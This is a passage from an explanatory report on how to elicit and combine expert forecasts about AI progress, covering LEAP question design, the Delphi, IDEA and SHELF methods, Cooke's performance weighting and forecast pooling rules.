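Even a well-chosen panel produces useless numbers if its members interpret the question differently. If an organiser asks whether AI will be good at mathematics by 2030, each panellist has to decide what "good" means, and in 2030 the optimists and the sceptics can all say they were right. The organiser has to define the term in advance. The organiser also has to decide whether panellists answer alone or in a group, once or several times, and with a single probability or a range.

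### Questions that someone can resolve

LEAP's question about FrontierMath is a good example to follow, and Murphy and colleagues give its full text. Panellists forecast the highest accuracy that any AI model will have reached on the benchmark by certain dates. The question covers the first three tiers of problems and excludes a harder fourth tier that Epoch AI was still adding. It resolves according to the scores Epoch AI reports.

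The remaining text mostly covers what might go wrong. If Epoch AI changes the problems, the Forecasting Research Institute will commission a test on the set as it stood in April 2025. If nobody reports a score in the year before the deadline, perhaps because models have passed 90% and people have lost interest, the institute will decide the outcome with advice from at least three outside experts. It can also adjust or disqualify a score if a model seems to have trained on the problems. Planning for scores above 90% was worthwhile, because the best score passed that level more than four years before the 2030 deadline.

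The eight-hour question also needs to specify which version of METR's tasks counts, because METR has already changed versions once and a new version can change a model's measured time horizon even if the model is the same. It should specify whether METR's central estimate is enough or the whole uncertainty interval must lie above eight hours. It should also specify whether anyone else's estimate counts, because if so, Naam's reconstructed figure of 26.7 hours would settle the question.

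Panellists also need accurate current figures, and organisers often get these wrong. Murphy and colleagues told the panel that AI assisted with 2% of US work hours, but the economists who had produced that number later revised it to a range with a midpoint of 4.1%. The median forecast of 18% for 2030 was therefore nine times the figure the panellists had seen, but only about four times the revised one. In another question, a table gave the number of blue-collar jobs in 2024 as 4.53 million, which was the white-collar total, instead of 4.18 million. Anyone who used the table would have calculated growth of 11% in a year, although the text beside it gave the correct figure of 2.67%. The team also had to drop a question about AI in school classrooms because panellists had interpreted it in opposite ways.

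For outcomes that no dataset measures, LEAP's organisers plan to ask the panel on the resolution date for its best estimate of the true value. This allows more questions to be resolved, but the forecasters are then partly predicting their own later opinions.

LEAP asks for a probability when an event either happens or doesn't, and usually for the 25%, 50% and 75% quantiles when the outcome is a quantity. It scores probabilities with the Brier score and quantiles with a rule that penalises overestimates and underestimates differently. At the 25% quantile, each point of overestimation is penalised three times as heavily as a point of underestimation. Suppose a panellist's 25% quantile for a benchmark score is 60. The penalty is 7.5 if the score turns out to be 50 and 2.5 if it turns out to be 70. Panellists minimise their expected penalty by giving the value that they think the outcome has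 a 25% chance of falling below. Rules that reward honest forecasts in this way are called proper. But if only the top few forecasters win prize money, an extreme forecast may offer a better chance of winning than an honest one.

### Delphi, IDEA and SHELF

The simplest way to collect answers is a one-off survey, which each person answers alone. The Delphi method uses anonymous questionnaires and adds rounds of feedback and revision until the answers settle or the organiser ends the process. The feedback often includes the reasons people gave for their answers. Anonymity is meant to stop people from deferring to the most senior or most talkative member.

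Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer described an early trial in *An Experimental Application of the Delphi Method to the Use of Experts* (1963). Seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs it would take to cripple American arms production. Their answers ranged from 50 to 5,000 at first and from 167 to 360 after five questionnaires. The ratio of the highest answer to the lowest had fallen from 100 to about 2, but nobody could tell whether the group had moved closer to the truth, since people may change their answers because they have learned something or because they dislike being the outlier.

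Tests on questions with known answers are more encouraging. Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed them in *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999). Delphi groups were more accurate than the average of separate individual answers, which is what a one-off survey provides, in 12 studies, less accurate in two and tied in two. They were more accurate than ordinary face-to-face groups in five comparisons, less accurate in one and tied in two. This is decent evidence that feedback helps, but the counts don't show by how much. Many of the participants were students answering general-knowledge questions, which is very different from specialists forecasting a new technology.

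IDEA, short for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate", is a Delphi method modified to include a discussion. Each participant first studies the question and answers it privately. A facilitator then shows everyone the anonymised answers and runs a discussion, in which participants share evidence and discover where they have understood the question differently. They don't have to reach agreement. Each participant then gives a second private estimate, and the organiser averages the second estimates.

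For quantities, IDEA participants give four numbers in a fixed order: the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, their best guess, and how confident they are that the range contains the true value. The range comes first because people who start with a best guess tend to stay too close to it when they choose the ends of the range. Participants choose their own confidence level because people asked for a range at a set level, such as 90%, tend to make it much too narrow. Andrew Speirs-Bridge and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing overconfidence in the interval judgments of experts*, found that experts were less overconfident when they chose the range first and then stated their own confidence in it.

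The organiser then converts the ranges to a common level of confidence. Suppose an expert thinks the longest time horizon at the end of a year will be between 12 and 40 hours, with a best guess of 24, and is 60% confident in the range. To get an 80% range, the organiser multiplies the distance from the best guess to each end by 80/60, which gives 8 to about 45 hours. The correction is rough because it assumes the range widens in proportion to confidence.

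The developers of IDEA first tried it in IARPA's geopolitical tournaments. Victoria Hemming, Terry Walshe and colleagues later tested it on physical and biological quantities, which are closer to the problem of forecasting AI than political events are (*Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, 2018). They randomly assigned 76 people with varying expertise to eight groups, which forecast 14 future outcomes on the Great Barrier Reef. The pooled group forecasts almost always beat the individual ones, and the second round improved both. Part of the gain came from removing ambiguities in the questions. Every group used IDEA, so the trial can't show that IDEA is better than an ordinary Delphi.

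In SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, a small group of experts agrees on one distribution. The experts review a common file of evidence, and each privately writes down a plausible range, a median and quartiles. The facilitator fits a curve to each set of answers, shows them all and leads a discussion of the differences. The group then agrees on what a rational, impartial observer would believe after listening to them, so an expert can accept the group's curve without abandoning a personal view. Finally, the facilitator tells the group what the agreed curve implies, such as a 5% chance of exceeding some value, and the experts adjust the curve if the implication seems wrong.

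SHELF has had fewer tests. In *A comparison of prior elicitation aggregation using the classical method and SHELF* (2021), Cameron Williams and colleagues used an elicitation for a clinical trial to compare SHELF with an equal-weight average and Cooke's method, which weights experts by their scores. All three did better than the individual experts, and SHELF did best. But this was a single exercise in medicine, and a good facilitator may account for much of the result.

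SHELF seems most useful for a few important inputs to a model, when the experts disagree moderately and can spend a day or so on them. It would be a poor choice for estimating the chance of an AI catastrophe. The 2022 tournament followed much the same steps as IDEA, yet the experts and superforecasters barely moved towards each other. A single agreed curve would have hidden this lasting disagreement, which was the most important thing the organisers learned.

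### How wording changes the answers

AI Impacts, a research group, ran large one-off surveys of AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Its *FAQ* describes the 2023 design. The organisers wrote to about 20,000 people, everyone they could reach who had published at one of six leading AI venues, and 2,778 took part (a 15% response rate). They paid respondents about $50 each, and the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress" to avoid disproportionately attracting people worried about AI risk. Before the survey, the organisers had test respondents talk through the questions aloud to learn how people interpreted them. Each survey respondent saw a random selection of the questions.

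Random selection also let the organisers test the wording. For questions about dates, some respondents estimated the number of years until an event had a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of having happened (the "fixed-probabilities" version). Others estimated how likely the event was within, for example, 10, 20 or 50 years (the "fixed-years" version). Each version supplies three points on the same curve of probability against time, so the answers should agree, but the fixed-years version tends to give later dates. Sarma and colleagues report that framing can shift the estimates by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same. Organisers can reduce the problem by giving each version to half the panel and reporting both.

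Changing the event from "every task" to "every occupation" had a much larger effect. In the 2023 survey, the median forecast was 2047 for every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, meaning every occupation. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation, and the second date should be no later than the first. Sarma and colleagues explain the later date by saying that full automation also requires economic deployment, but the organisers told respondents to both questions to think about feasibility, not adoption. The 69-year gap is therefore better evidence of how people answer such questions than of how long AI takes to spread. Perhaps respondents think of benchmarks when asked about tasks and of surgeons and judges when asked about occupations.

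These figures are now out of date. The previous survey, a year earlier, had given 2060 and 2164, so the dates became 13 and 48 years earlier in a single year. AI Impacts keeps its questions almost identical, so new wording can't explain the change. The sample did expand from two publication venues to six, which makes the two surveys slightly less comparable. AI Impacts said that 2024 results were coming but included none in its account of the method. Judging by the date and respondents, that survey is probably the December 2024 one in which Todd found a median of about 2054 for solving a famous mathematics problem.

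Changing the wording of a question sometimes makes little difference. AI Impacts asked for the percentage chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control in three versions, and the medians were all 5% or 10%. But Yarrow Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*, points to a 2023 survey in which the institute used two answer formats and got very different results. When it asked for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median was 5%. When it asked for a "1 in X" chance and gave examples such as being struck by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times smaller. Neither number deserves much trust, because someone who thinks an event is very unlikely may write 1% or 5% simply because those feel like small percentages, while a list of freak accidents suggests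 that the answer should be tiny. An organiser who tries only one format for a rare event can't tell how much the format affected the answers.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

LEAP surveys the same people repeatedly. Its 339 experts include 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy researchers. Sixty superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions. Murphy and colleagues wanted experts whom a policymaker would be likely to consult, so they listed highly cited researchers, contributors to leading AI models and staff of prominent think tanks. Fewer than one in ten of those listed took part. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement in which concern about AI risk is common, made up 14% of those invited but 28% of respondents, while employees of the top AI companies made up 18% of those invited but 8% of respondents.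 The organisers weight the answers to correct for these differences, and say that doing so hardly changes the results. Weighting can't correct for differences they didn't measure. For example, the people who joined may find forecasting more worthwhile than those who declined.

Each survey has five or six questions. The median expert spends 44 minutes on it and the median superforecaster 90, while AI Impacts asks for about 15. Experts receive $2,000 for a full year of 12 surveys, with further prizes for accuracy. The organisers plan to run the panel for at least three years. The surveys have run somewhat less often than monthly, as the first wave began in June 2025 and the ninth ended on 10 June 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026).

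Panellists also write a rationale for each forecast. In the first three waves, experts and superforecasters wrote more than 600,000 words, and experts averaged 92 words a forecast. People and language models judge the rationales, and the best ones win prizes. The rationales are most useful for explaining disagreement. If one expert forecasts 9% of work hours and another 30%, their rationales may show whether they disagree about what AI will be able to do or about how fast companies will adopt it. The organisers also use written answers to create new questions. In the first wave they asked what would limit AI systems in 2030, and in the second they asked everyone to make forecasts about a list of the most common answers.

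LEAP resembles Delphi in that people answer privately and can later see what others said. The gap between rounds is much longer, because the organisers intend to repeat a question about once a year. The first repeated question, asked again after nine months, was about AI's place on the ten-level scale of technological importance. The Forecasting Research Institute found that among people who answered both times, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. Because the same people answered both times, these rises can't be due to a change in who took the survey, which is much harder to rule out with one-off surveys.

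### The question about slow, moderate and rapid progress

One of LEAP's first questions was badly worded, even though a careful team wrote it. It described three scenarios for AI capabilities at the end of 2030. Under slow progress, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. Under moderate progress, it can do almost all such jobs of up to five days. Under rapid progress, no human freelancer can outperform it, and it can do years of research in months or even days. The team then asked "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened.

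In November 2025 the institute reported that the average expert thought there was a 23% chance of rapid progress and a 28% chance of slow progress. But the question had asked for shares of a future vote, not probabilities. Bouchard explained the difference with a volcano. Suppose we ask what percentage of volcanologists in 2050 will say that a certain volcano has erupted since today. They will nearly all agree, so the answer will be close to 0% or 100%. Someone who thinks an eruption is slightly more likely than not might therefore answer 100%, even though they put its probability only slightly above 50%.

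A blogger who writes as titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, separated three questions that the institute had mixed up. The main text reported the chance that progress would be rapid. A footnote described the chance that panellists would choose "rapid". The survey itself had asked what share of them would choose it. To see how the share relates to the chance, let *p* be a panellist's probability of rapid progress, *a* the share of the panel that would choose "rapid" if progress really were rapid, and *b* the share that would choose it anyway if progress were not. The expected share is then

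*s* = *p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*.

This equals *p* for every panellist only if the future panel is unanimous and right, so that *a* is 100% and *b* is 0%. The scenarios are so fuzzy that the panel is bound to split. In an example close to titotal's, a panellist gives rapid progress a 23% chance and expects 85% of the panel to choose it if it happens and 20% if it doesn't. The expected share is 35%, which is the best answer under LEAP's rule for such questions because the rule penalises the squared error. If it penalised the absolute error instead, the best answer would be 20%.

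More troublingly, with the same values of *a* and *b*, an answer of 23% implies that the panellist gives rapid progress less than a 5% chance. If everyone had instead misread the question and stated their own probability, the average really would be 23%. Nobody knows how many panellists misread it. At least one superforecaster admitted to doing so, and the scenarios ran to several pages with no reminder of the question at the end. The question also gave a misleading description of the future voters. It described a panel with 40% computer scientists and 10% economists, but among the 339 experts the shares were 22% and 20%.

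The institute first defended its use of probabilities. It had chosen a vote because there was no other way to settle which scenario came true, and it needed a settled answer to score the forecasts and reward accuracy. One of its researchers also argued that predicting a panel's verdict is useful because it separates a stubborn expert's own view from what that expert thinks colleagues will conclude. These are reasonable arguments for asking experts to predict the vote, but they don't justify reporting the answers as the probability of the scenario itself. By 2 December, after exchanges with titotal, the institute had corrected the report and its announcement to say that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. Uncorrected copies and the "23% chance" figure still circulate.

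The correction fixed the description, but we still can't tell what the experts believed. Titotal suggests asking directly for the probability of each scenario, which can't be scored, and adding separate, scorable questions about the panel's vote. That would have made the survey slightly longer but avoided the problem. The institute is right that this was one question out of 18 and that its main findings don't depend on it, but it was also the question closest to what most readers want to know.

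The correction doesn't address Bouchard's original complaint. Even the slow scenario includes robots that can load a dishwasher in some homes, and there was no option for less progress. A panellist who expected AI to stall had to choose "slow" as the nearest match, and setting the lowest option so high may have raised everyone's expectations. One of the report's authors replied that some people thought AI had already reached the slow scenario. If so, the panellists disagreed about the present as well as the future, and a single question couldn't separate the two disagreements.

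Other surveys from the institute are easier to interpret. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, economists gave a 47% probability that the moderate-progress scenario would most closely match the world in 2030, and 14% for the rapid-progress scenario. LEAP's eighth wave still relied on the panel's future opinion for its question about artificial general intelligence, but the question asked for the probability that more than half of the panellists would agree that such a system exists before 2100, which makes it much clearer whether the answer is a probability or a share.

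Reporting the answers still takes some care. The median expert gave an 80% chance that the panel would agree before 2100 and, if it did, a median year of 2050. Together these imply only a 40% chance of agreement by 2050, although the Forecasting Research Institute summarised them as a median forecast of 2050. The overall chance reaches 50% when the chance conditional on agreement before 2100 reaches 62.5%. The experts' conditional forecasts were 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, which puts the overall median at roughly 2057.

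## Scoring experts on questions with known answers

A panel median gives an expert whose ranges are always too narrow as much influence as one who judges uncertainty well. Roger Cooke's classical model is meant to distinguish them. Along with the target questions, whose answers the organiser wants to estimate, the experts answer calibration questions from the same field. They don't know the answers to these, but the organiser does or soon will. Each expert's scores on the calibration questions determine the weight of that expert's answers to the target questions. Cooke (2013) explains in *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model* that the name comes from an analogy with classical hypothesis testing, because the organiser treats each expert as a hypothesis and checks how well the data support it.

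### From answers to weights

For each question, an expert gives 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles. These create four bins: below the 5% quantile, from there to the median, from the median to the 95% quantile, and above it. If the expert is calibrated, 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers should fall into them in the long run. Call these expected shares *p*₁ to *p*₄, and the shares observed on *N* calibration questions *s*₁ to *s*₄. The organiser calculates

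2*N* × Σ *s*ᵢ ln(*s*ᵢ/*p*ᵢ).

The sum is the relative information of the observed shares to the expected ones. It is zero when they match and grows as they diverge, and an empty bin adds nothing. For a calibrated expert answering unrelated questions, the whole expression roughly follows a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The calibration score, which Cooke prefers to call statistical accuracy, is the probability that a calibrated expert would get a value at least this large by chance, so higher scores are better.

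Two hypothetical experts each answer ten questions. Expert A's bins contain 1, 4, 4 and 1 of the true answers. The statistic is 0.89 and the calibration score is 0.83, the highest possible with ten questions, because a perfect score would require half an answer in each outer bin. Expert B's bins contain 3, 2, 2 and 3, so six of the ten true answers lie outside B's ranges, which should have contained nine. The statistic is 15.0 and the score is 0.0018.

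A second score measures informativeness. Cooke (2022), in *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment*, gives the procedure. For each question, the organiser finds the smallest interval that contains every expert's quantiles and the true answer, and usually extends it by 10% at both ends. If *r*ᵢ is the share of this interval that bin *i* takes up, the information score is

Σ *p*ᵢ ln(*p*ᵢ/*r*ᵢ),

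averaged over the questions. An expert who spreads the probability evenly over the interval scores zero. When the plausible answers differ by orders of magnitude, as they might for time horizons several years ahead, the organiser measures the shares on a logarithmic scale.

Suppose the ten questions ask for benchmark scores, so the interval runs from 0 to 100. A's quantiles are typically 30, 50 and 70, which gives an information score of 0.55. B's are typically 40, 50 and 60, a range half as wide, which gives about twice the score, 1.15. An expert's weight is proportional to the product of that expert's two scores.

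| | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| True answers in the four bins | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 3, 2, 2, 3 |
| Calibration score | 0.83 | 0.0018 |
| Information score | 0.55 | 1.15 |
| Product | 0.46 | 0.0021 |
| Weight | 99.5% | 0.5% |

The pooled forecast is the weighted average of the experts' distributions, so here it is almost identical to A's. B's narrower ranges do little to offset B's low calibration score, because information scores within a panel usually differ by a factor of three at most, while calibration scores differ by factors of thousands or more. Informativeness therefore matters mainly between experts with similar calibration. If B's bins had contained 1, 6, 2 and 1 answers, B's calibration score would have been 0.39 and the two weights would have been almost equal.

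The organiser also sets a cutoff and gives no weight to experts whose calibration score is below it. In the standard version, the organiser tries every cutoff that changes the result and keeps the one whose pooled forecast scores best on the calibration questions. A common variant, called item weights, uses the information score for each question instead of the average, so an expert who gives a wide range on one question loses weight only on that question.

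In *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, Clemen (2008) asked whether this scheme gives experts a reason to answer each question honestly. It does, but only over a long series of questions. An expert whose ranges contain all ten answers, five on each side of the median, has a calibration score of 0.55, lower than A's. An expert who knew every answer could raise that score by deliberately giving two ranges that miss the answer.

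Cooke considers scoring each question separately, as the Brier score does, worse than scoring them together. In his example, two forecasters each give 1,000 daily forecasts of rain, using the same probabilities equally often. The first is perfectly calibrated. For the second, it never rains when the forecast is below 50% and always rains when it is above. The second forecaster is badly calibrated but has the better Brier score, 0.08 against 0.17, which Cooke regards as a fault in the Brier score. But many people would prefer the second forecaster, because those forecasts show exactly which days will be wet. The classical model is good at identifying people who judge their own uncertainty accurately, but they aren't always the most knowledgeable.

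### How the method has performed

Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, examined 33 professional studies from 2006 to March 2015, on subjects ranging from volcanoes to airport safety. All 320 participants were established in their fields, but only 87 had a calibration score above 0.05, and about a third scored below 0.0001. Reputation doesn't identify the experts who perform well. In a review of six panels that Colson and Cooke cite, experts' ratings of each other matched experience and publication records but not performance. This is a concern for AI panels such as LEAP, which recruited partly by citations and prominence.

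The main comparison of performance weights with equal weights uses the same 33 studies. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) scores each pooled forecast by multiplying its calibration score by its information score. On this measure, performance weights beat equal weights in all but one study. However, this test used the same questions to set the weights and to judge the result, which favours performance weights.

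For a fairer test, Colson and Cooke set the weights with 80% of the calibration questions and scored the pooled forecast on the other 20%, repeating this for every possible split. The performance-weighted forecast scored higher than the equal-weighted one in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, a result that strong would occur about one time in a thousand. The performance-weighted forecast's combined score was typically 3.4 times the equal-weighted one's on the original questions, but only 1.4 times on the held-out ones.

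The remaining advantage came from narrower ranges. On held-out questions, the performance-weighted forecast was about twice as informative but somewhat less well calibrated. The result is therefore less impressive than the number of wins suggests. With ten calibration questions, only two are held out at a time, and two answers are a weak check on whether ranges are too narrow, which favors the narrower forecast. When Colson and Cooke split the questions in half, performance weights won in 22 of the 33 studies. That could be because calibration was tested more strictly or because the weights rested on fewer questions, and the data don't show which.

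Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, extended the data to 49 studies with 530 experts, and performance weights did better in the held-out comparison in 42 of them. They also tested whether the differences between experts could be luck. For each study, they randomly reassigned the answers to each question among the panel members 1,000 times, so that each reshuffled "expert" had a mixture of everyone's answers. The real panel's average calibration score exceeded 95% of the reshuffled averages in 20 of the 49 studies, compared with about 2.5 expected if experts differed only by luck.

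This is strong evidence that some people are consistently better than others at judging their own uncertainty, at least within one questionnaire. But Cooke and colleagues estimate that luck may be enough to explain the differences in about a fifth of the studies, and equal weights would lose little there.

Performance weighting helps less when the reader wants only a single best estimate. Cooke and colleagues measured how far the median of each pooled forecast was from the truth, on the same questions that set the weights. The average of the experts' medians was typically 1.65 times as far from the truth as the performance-weighted forecast and 1.46 times as far as the equal-weighted one. Most of the improvement came from pooling whole distributions instead of medians. Using performance weights instead of equal weights reduced the typical error by about 12%.

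### Doubts about the weights

Clemen also doubted that performance weights would keep their advantage on new questions. To test this, Clemen removed one calibration question at a time, recalculated the weights and used them to predict the missing answer. Performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be due to chance. Other researchers later applied this leave-one-out method to 40 studies and found no significant difference.

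Cooke replied that leaving out one question biases the test against performance weights, and gave the example of a coin that one expert says has an 80% chance of heads and another says has a 20% chance. If the coin lands heads five times and tails five times, the experts deserve equal weight and the pooled forecast is 50%. If one of the tails is left out, the first expert gets four times the weight of the second. The pooled forecast for heads then rises to 68%, which gives the missing tail only 32%. The same happens with every toss, because leaving out an answer always shifts weight towards the expert who predicted it badly.

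The bias is real, though the example exaggerates it by using experts with opposite views. Other tests avoid the bias. *Response to discussants* (Cooke, 2008) splits the calibration questions of 13 studies into halves and uses each half to set the weights for predicting the other. Performance weights won 20 of the 26 comparisons. Clemen's result is consistent with this, because even if performance weights won three times in four, a sample of 14 studies would show nine wins or fewer about a quarter of the time.

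The evidence favours Cooke on this point, but much of it comes from Cooke and close collaborators. It also concerns only calibration questions. According to Colson and Cooke's 2018 review, researchers later observed the answers to target questions in two of 45 earlier studies and none of the 33 newer ones.

The small number of calibration questions is a more serious problem. Cooke simulated an expert whose 90% ranges contain the truth only 60% of the time. This expert's calibration score falls below 0.05 in just 36% of cases with five questions and 54% with ten. Even with ten, the overconfident expert outscores a perfectly calibrated one 14% of the time. Cooke argues that ten questions are still enough to reveal gross differences between experts, and that most panels have such differences. In the 33 studies, the best expert's calibration score was typically hundreds of thousands of times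 the worst expert's.

That justifies giving very little weight to the worst experts, but it is a poor reason to trust the exact weights of the others. A 2018 study of ice sheets had 20 experts and 16 calibration questions. Cooke and colleagues recalculated the experts' weights using every possible set of 13 of the 16 questions. Eight experts received some weight at least once, and for seven of them the weight ranged from 0% to 100%. Cooke and colleagues accept that such tests support the method in general but not the weights in any one study.

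The weights also tend to go to very few people. One expert received all the weight in 15 of the 33 studies, or in 13 if the organiser used item weights. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, reply that "weight zero does not mean value zero", because other experts may already have contributed the same knowledge. They describe an earlier ice-sheet study in which removing an expert with no weight lowered the pooled forecast's calibration score from 0.7 to 0.3. But that expert's answers affected the result only by widening the intervals used for the information scores, so the example seems to be better evidence that the weights are fragile than that the expert contributed much.

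Giving one expert all the weight did no obvious harm in the held-out tests. Across the 49 studies, performance weights had a larger advantage when one expert received all the weight than when several shared it. Relying on one expert would be harder to accept in a forecast about AI, where experts with similar information disagree about how the whole field will develop. It would remove that disagreement from the result on the basis of perhaps ten short questions. Some practitioners set the cutoff low enough to include every expert. Cooke says this gives up some of the theoretical guarantee of honest answers but has worked well in practice.

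An organiser can also test the weights before using them. In a study of surgical procedures, performance weights did better than equal weights on the full set of calibration questions but much worse on held-out ones. Colson and Cooke suggest that equal weights may be better in such a case.

### Calibration questions for AI

The method works only if performance on the calibration questions predicts performance on the target questions. General-knowledge questions are unsuitable because, as Colson and Cooke note, experts answer them no better than other people do, and the scores don't predict how well experts answer questions in their own field. Hanea and Nane prefer questions from exactly the same field as the targets, with answers that will appear soon after the elicitation. The next best options are past results from that field that the experts haven't seen and upcoming results from a neighbouring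 field. Past results from a neighbouring field are a last resort.

Evaluators and AI companies constantly produce numbers they haven't yet published, which provide plenty of material for calibration questions. METR's result for the Mythos preview would have made a good question for forecasts of the eight-hour milestone. The organiser could have asked experts for the 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles of the result before METR published it. Evaluators could also supply new models' scores on private problem sets, or the cost of running a model on a fixed set of tasks.

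Forecasts of AI's economic effects need different questions, such as the share of firms using AI in the next official survey, a company's revenue in its next quarterly report, or the electricity use of data centres in a region. Each question should specify which release of the data counts.

Some experts may already know the answers. Employees of AI companies often see benchmark results and revenue figures before anyone else, so their scores could reflect access more than judgment. An organiser can ask them to declare what they have seen and drop those questions from their scores. If the answer is public but obscure, an interviewer needs to be present, because a panellist could look it up with a search engine or an AI assistant. AI systems on the panel may have been trained on the answer, so the only safe questions for them are those whose answers are published after the test.

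The calibration score assumes that the questions are unrelated, but questions about AI rarely are. Suppose an expert who is well calibrated over many years faces ten benchmark questions during a year of unexpectedly fast progress, and the expert's bins, from lowest to highest, contain 0, 2, 3 and 5 of the answers. The calibration score is 0.0006, and the expert loses nearly all influence. The weight goes to whoever gave the highest forecasts, whether they had real insight or are always optimistic. A year of unexpectedly slow progress would favour pessimists in the same way. Spreading the questions over different periods and subjects helps, especially if some concern quantities that change slowly, such as public opinion. Ten benchmark scores from one new model should count as far fewer than ten questions.

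Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15 calibration questions, up from an older rule of eight to ten. For AI, 20 unrelated questions would be a better minimum. With 20, a calibrated expert should have on average one answer in each outer bin. With ten, the average is only half an answer, and the chi-squared approximation is poor. Capabilities and economic effects each need their own set, because Hanea and Nane say nobody yet knows how well experts' skill transfers to neighbouring subjects. A panel covering both would therefore have to answer 40 questions, which is a lot to ask of busy people.

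A standing panel can spread the questions over several surveys. LEAP could collect 20 questions in about four of its surveys if all of them resolved quickly. It usually asks for 25%, 50% and 75% quantiles, which create four bins, each expected to contain 25% of the answers. Twenty questions would therefore give an expected count of five per bin, the usual rule-of-thumb minimum for a chi-squared test. However, these quantiles don't measure how well experts judge extreme outcomes, which matter a great deal in AI. The method also suits quantities much better than yes-or-no questions. An organiser could ask for quantiles of the longest time horizon at the end of 2028, but a question about whether AI will solve a particular mathematics problem would need a different scoring method.

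### Scores for questions ten years away

Colson and Cooke describe the closest precedent for a long-range AI forecast, a study of invasive species in the Great Lakes. Nine experts answered 13 calibration questions about 2006, such as the weight of fish landed and the number of days people spent fishing, before the government published the figures. For the target questions, they estimated the same quantities in 2025, and what those quantities would have been if ocean-going ships had never brought foreign species into the lakes. Performance weighting gave two experts 65% and 35% of the weight and the other seven none. Equal weighting produced similar medians, but its ranges were on average 34% wider. Comparing both sets of ranges with what happened in 2025 would be a rare test of whether calibration scores remain useful over such a long period.

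For now there is no such evidence, and the 2022 tournament found no link between participants' short-run accuracy and their long-run views on risk. Even so, an expert whose 90% ranges miss the outcome four times in ten over the next six months has probably given ranges for 2036 that are too narrow as well. But a forecast for 2036 also depends on whether the current trend will continue, and questions about next quarter hardly test that. Two experts who extend the trend for six months can earn the same score and disagree completely about the following decade. AI's effects on society may be even harder to forecast, since Colson and Cooke caution that there may be no predictive expertise at all when an outcome depends heavily on behaviour.

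For questions that resolve within a year or two, performance weights are worth trying if they beat equal weights on held-out calibration questions. For a ten-year question, organisers would do better to use the scores to find overconfident experts, show them how often their ranges missed the true answer, and ask them to reconsider before giving their final answers. An organiser who also calculates a performance-weighted forecast for 2036 should report it next to the equal-weighted one, along with the number of experts who received any weight.

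## Pooling several forecasts into one

After choosing the weights, the organiser must still choose how to average the forecasts. If one expert gives a milestone a 10% chance of arriving this year and another gives it 60%, common pooling rules with equal weights produce combined forecasts ranging from 14% to 35%.

### The rules

The linear pool is the weighted average of the probabilities, Σ *w*ᵢ*p*ᵢ, where the weights *w*ᵢ sum to one. Here it gives 35%.

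The logarithmic pool averages the logarithms of the odds instead. An expert who gives probability *p*ᵢ has odds *o*ᵢ = *p*ᵢ/(1 − *p*ᵢ), and the pooled odds *o* satisfy

ln *o* = Σ *w*ᵢ ln *o*ᵢ.

The two experts' odds are 1/9 and 3/2. The pooled odds are the square root of their product, 0.41, which is a probability of 29%.

The median is the middle forecast. With two forecasts, it is their midpoint, again 35%. If a third expert says 20%, the median becomes 20%, while the linear pool gives 30% and the logarithmic pool 26%.

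Extremizing is a second step, applied to a forecast that is already pooled. It multiplies the pooled log-odds by a number *a* greater than one, which turns a pooled probability *p* into

*p*ᵃ / (*p*ᵃ + (1 − *p*)ᵃ).

With *a* = 2, the logarithmic pool's 29% becomes 14%.

The logarithmic pool lets one forecaster veto an outcome by assigning it 0%. If 19 panellists say 60% and one says 0.1%, the logarithmic pool gives 51% and the linear pool gives 57%. If the dissenter says 0% instead, the linear pool hardly changes but the logarithmic pool falls to zero. This sensitivity is useful when the dissenter has good evidence, but harmful if they were careless. The median has the opposite fault, since it stays at 60% even if the dissenter has excellent evidence.

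The two pools also suit different scores. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* pairs the linear pool with the Brier score, and the logarithmic pool with a score based on the logarithm of the probability assigned to the actual outcome. In the example, the experts' Brier scores average 0.485 if the milestone arrives and 0.185 if it doesn't. The linear pool beats both averages by 0.0625. Any other pooled forecast would score worse than the linear pool in one of the two cases.

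For a quantity such as an arrival date, the organiser can average the experts' probabilities at each date, which gives the linear pool, or average their quantiles. Quantile averaging takes the date of each expert's 5% quantile and averages those dates, then does the same for every other quantile. The two methods give very different results when experts disagree. Suppose one expert's forecast is a bell curve centred on 2028 and another's is centred on 2036, each with a standard deviation of one year. The linear pool has two humps, and its 90% range runs from about 2026.7 to 2037.3. Quantile averaging gives a single narrow hump with a 90% range from about 2030.4 to 2033.6, a period to which each expert gave less than a 1% chance. The logarithmic pool gives the same result as quantile averaging in this example.

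The linear pool therefore preserves disagreement, while the other two methods average it out. The median can remove it entirely. For example, if 11 panellists share the first expert's forecast and ten share the second's, the median probability at every date is the first expert's.

### When to extremize

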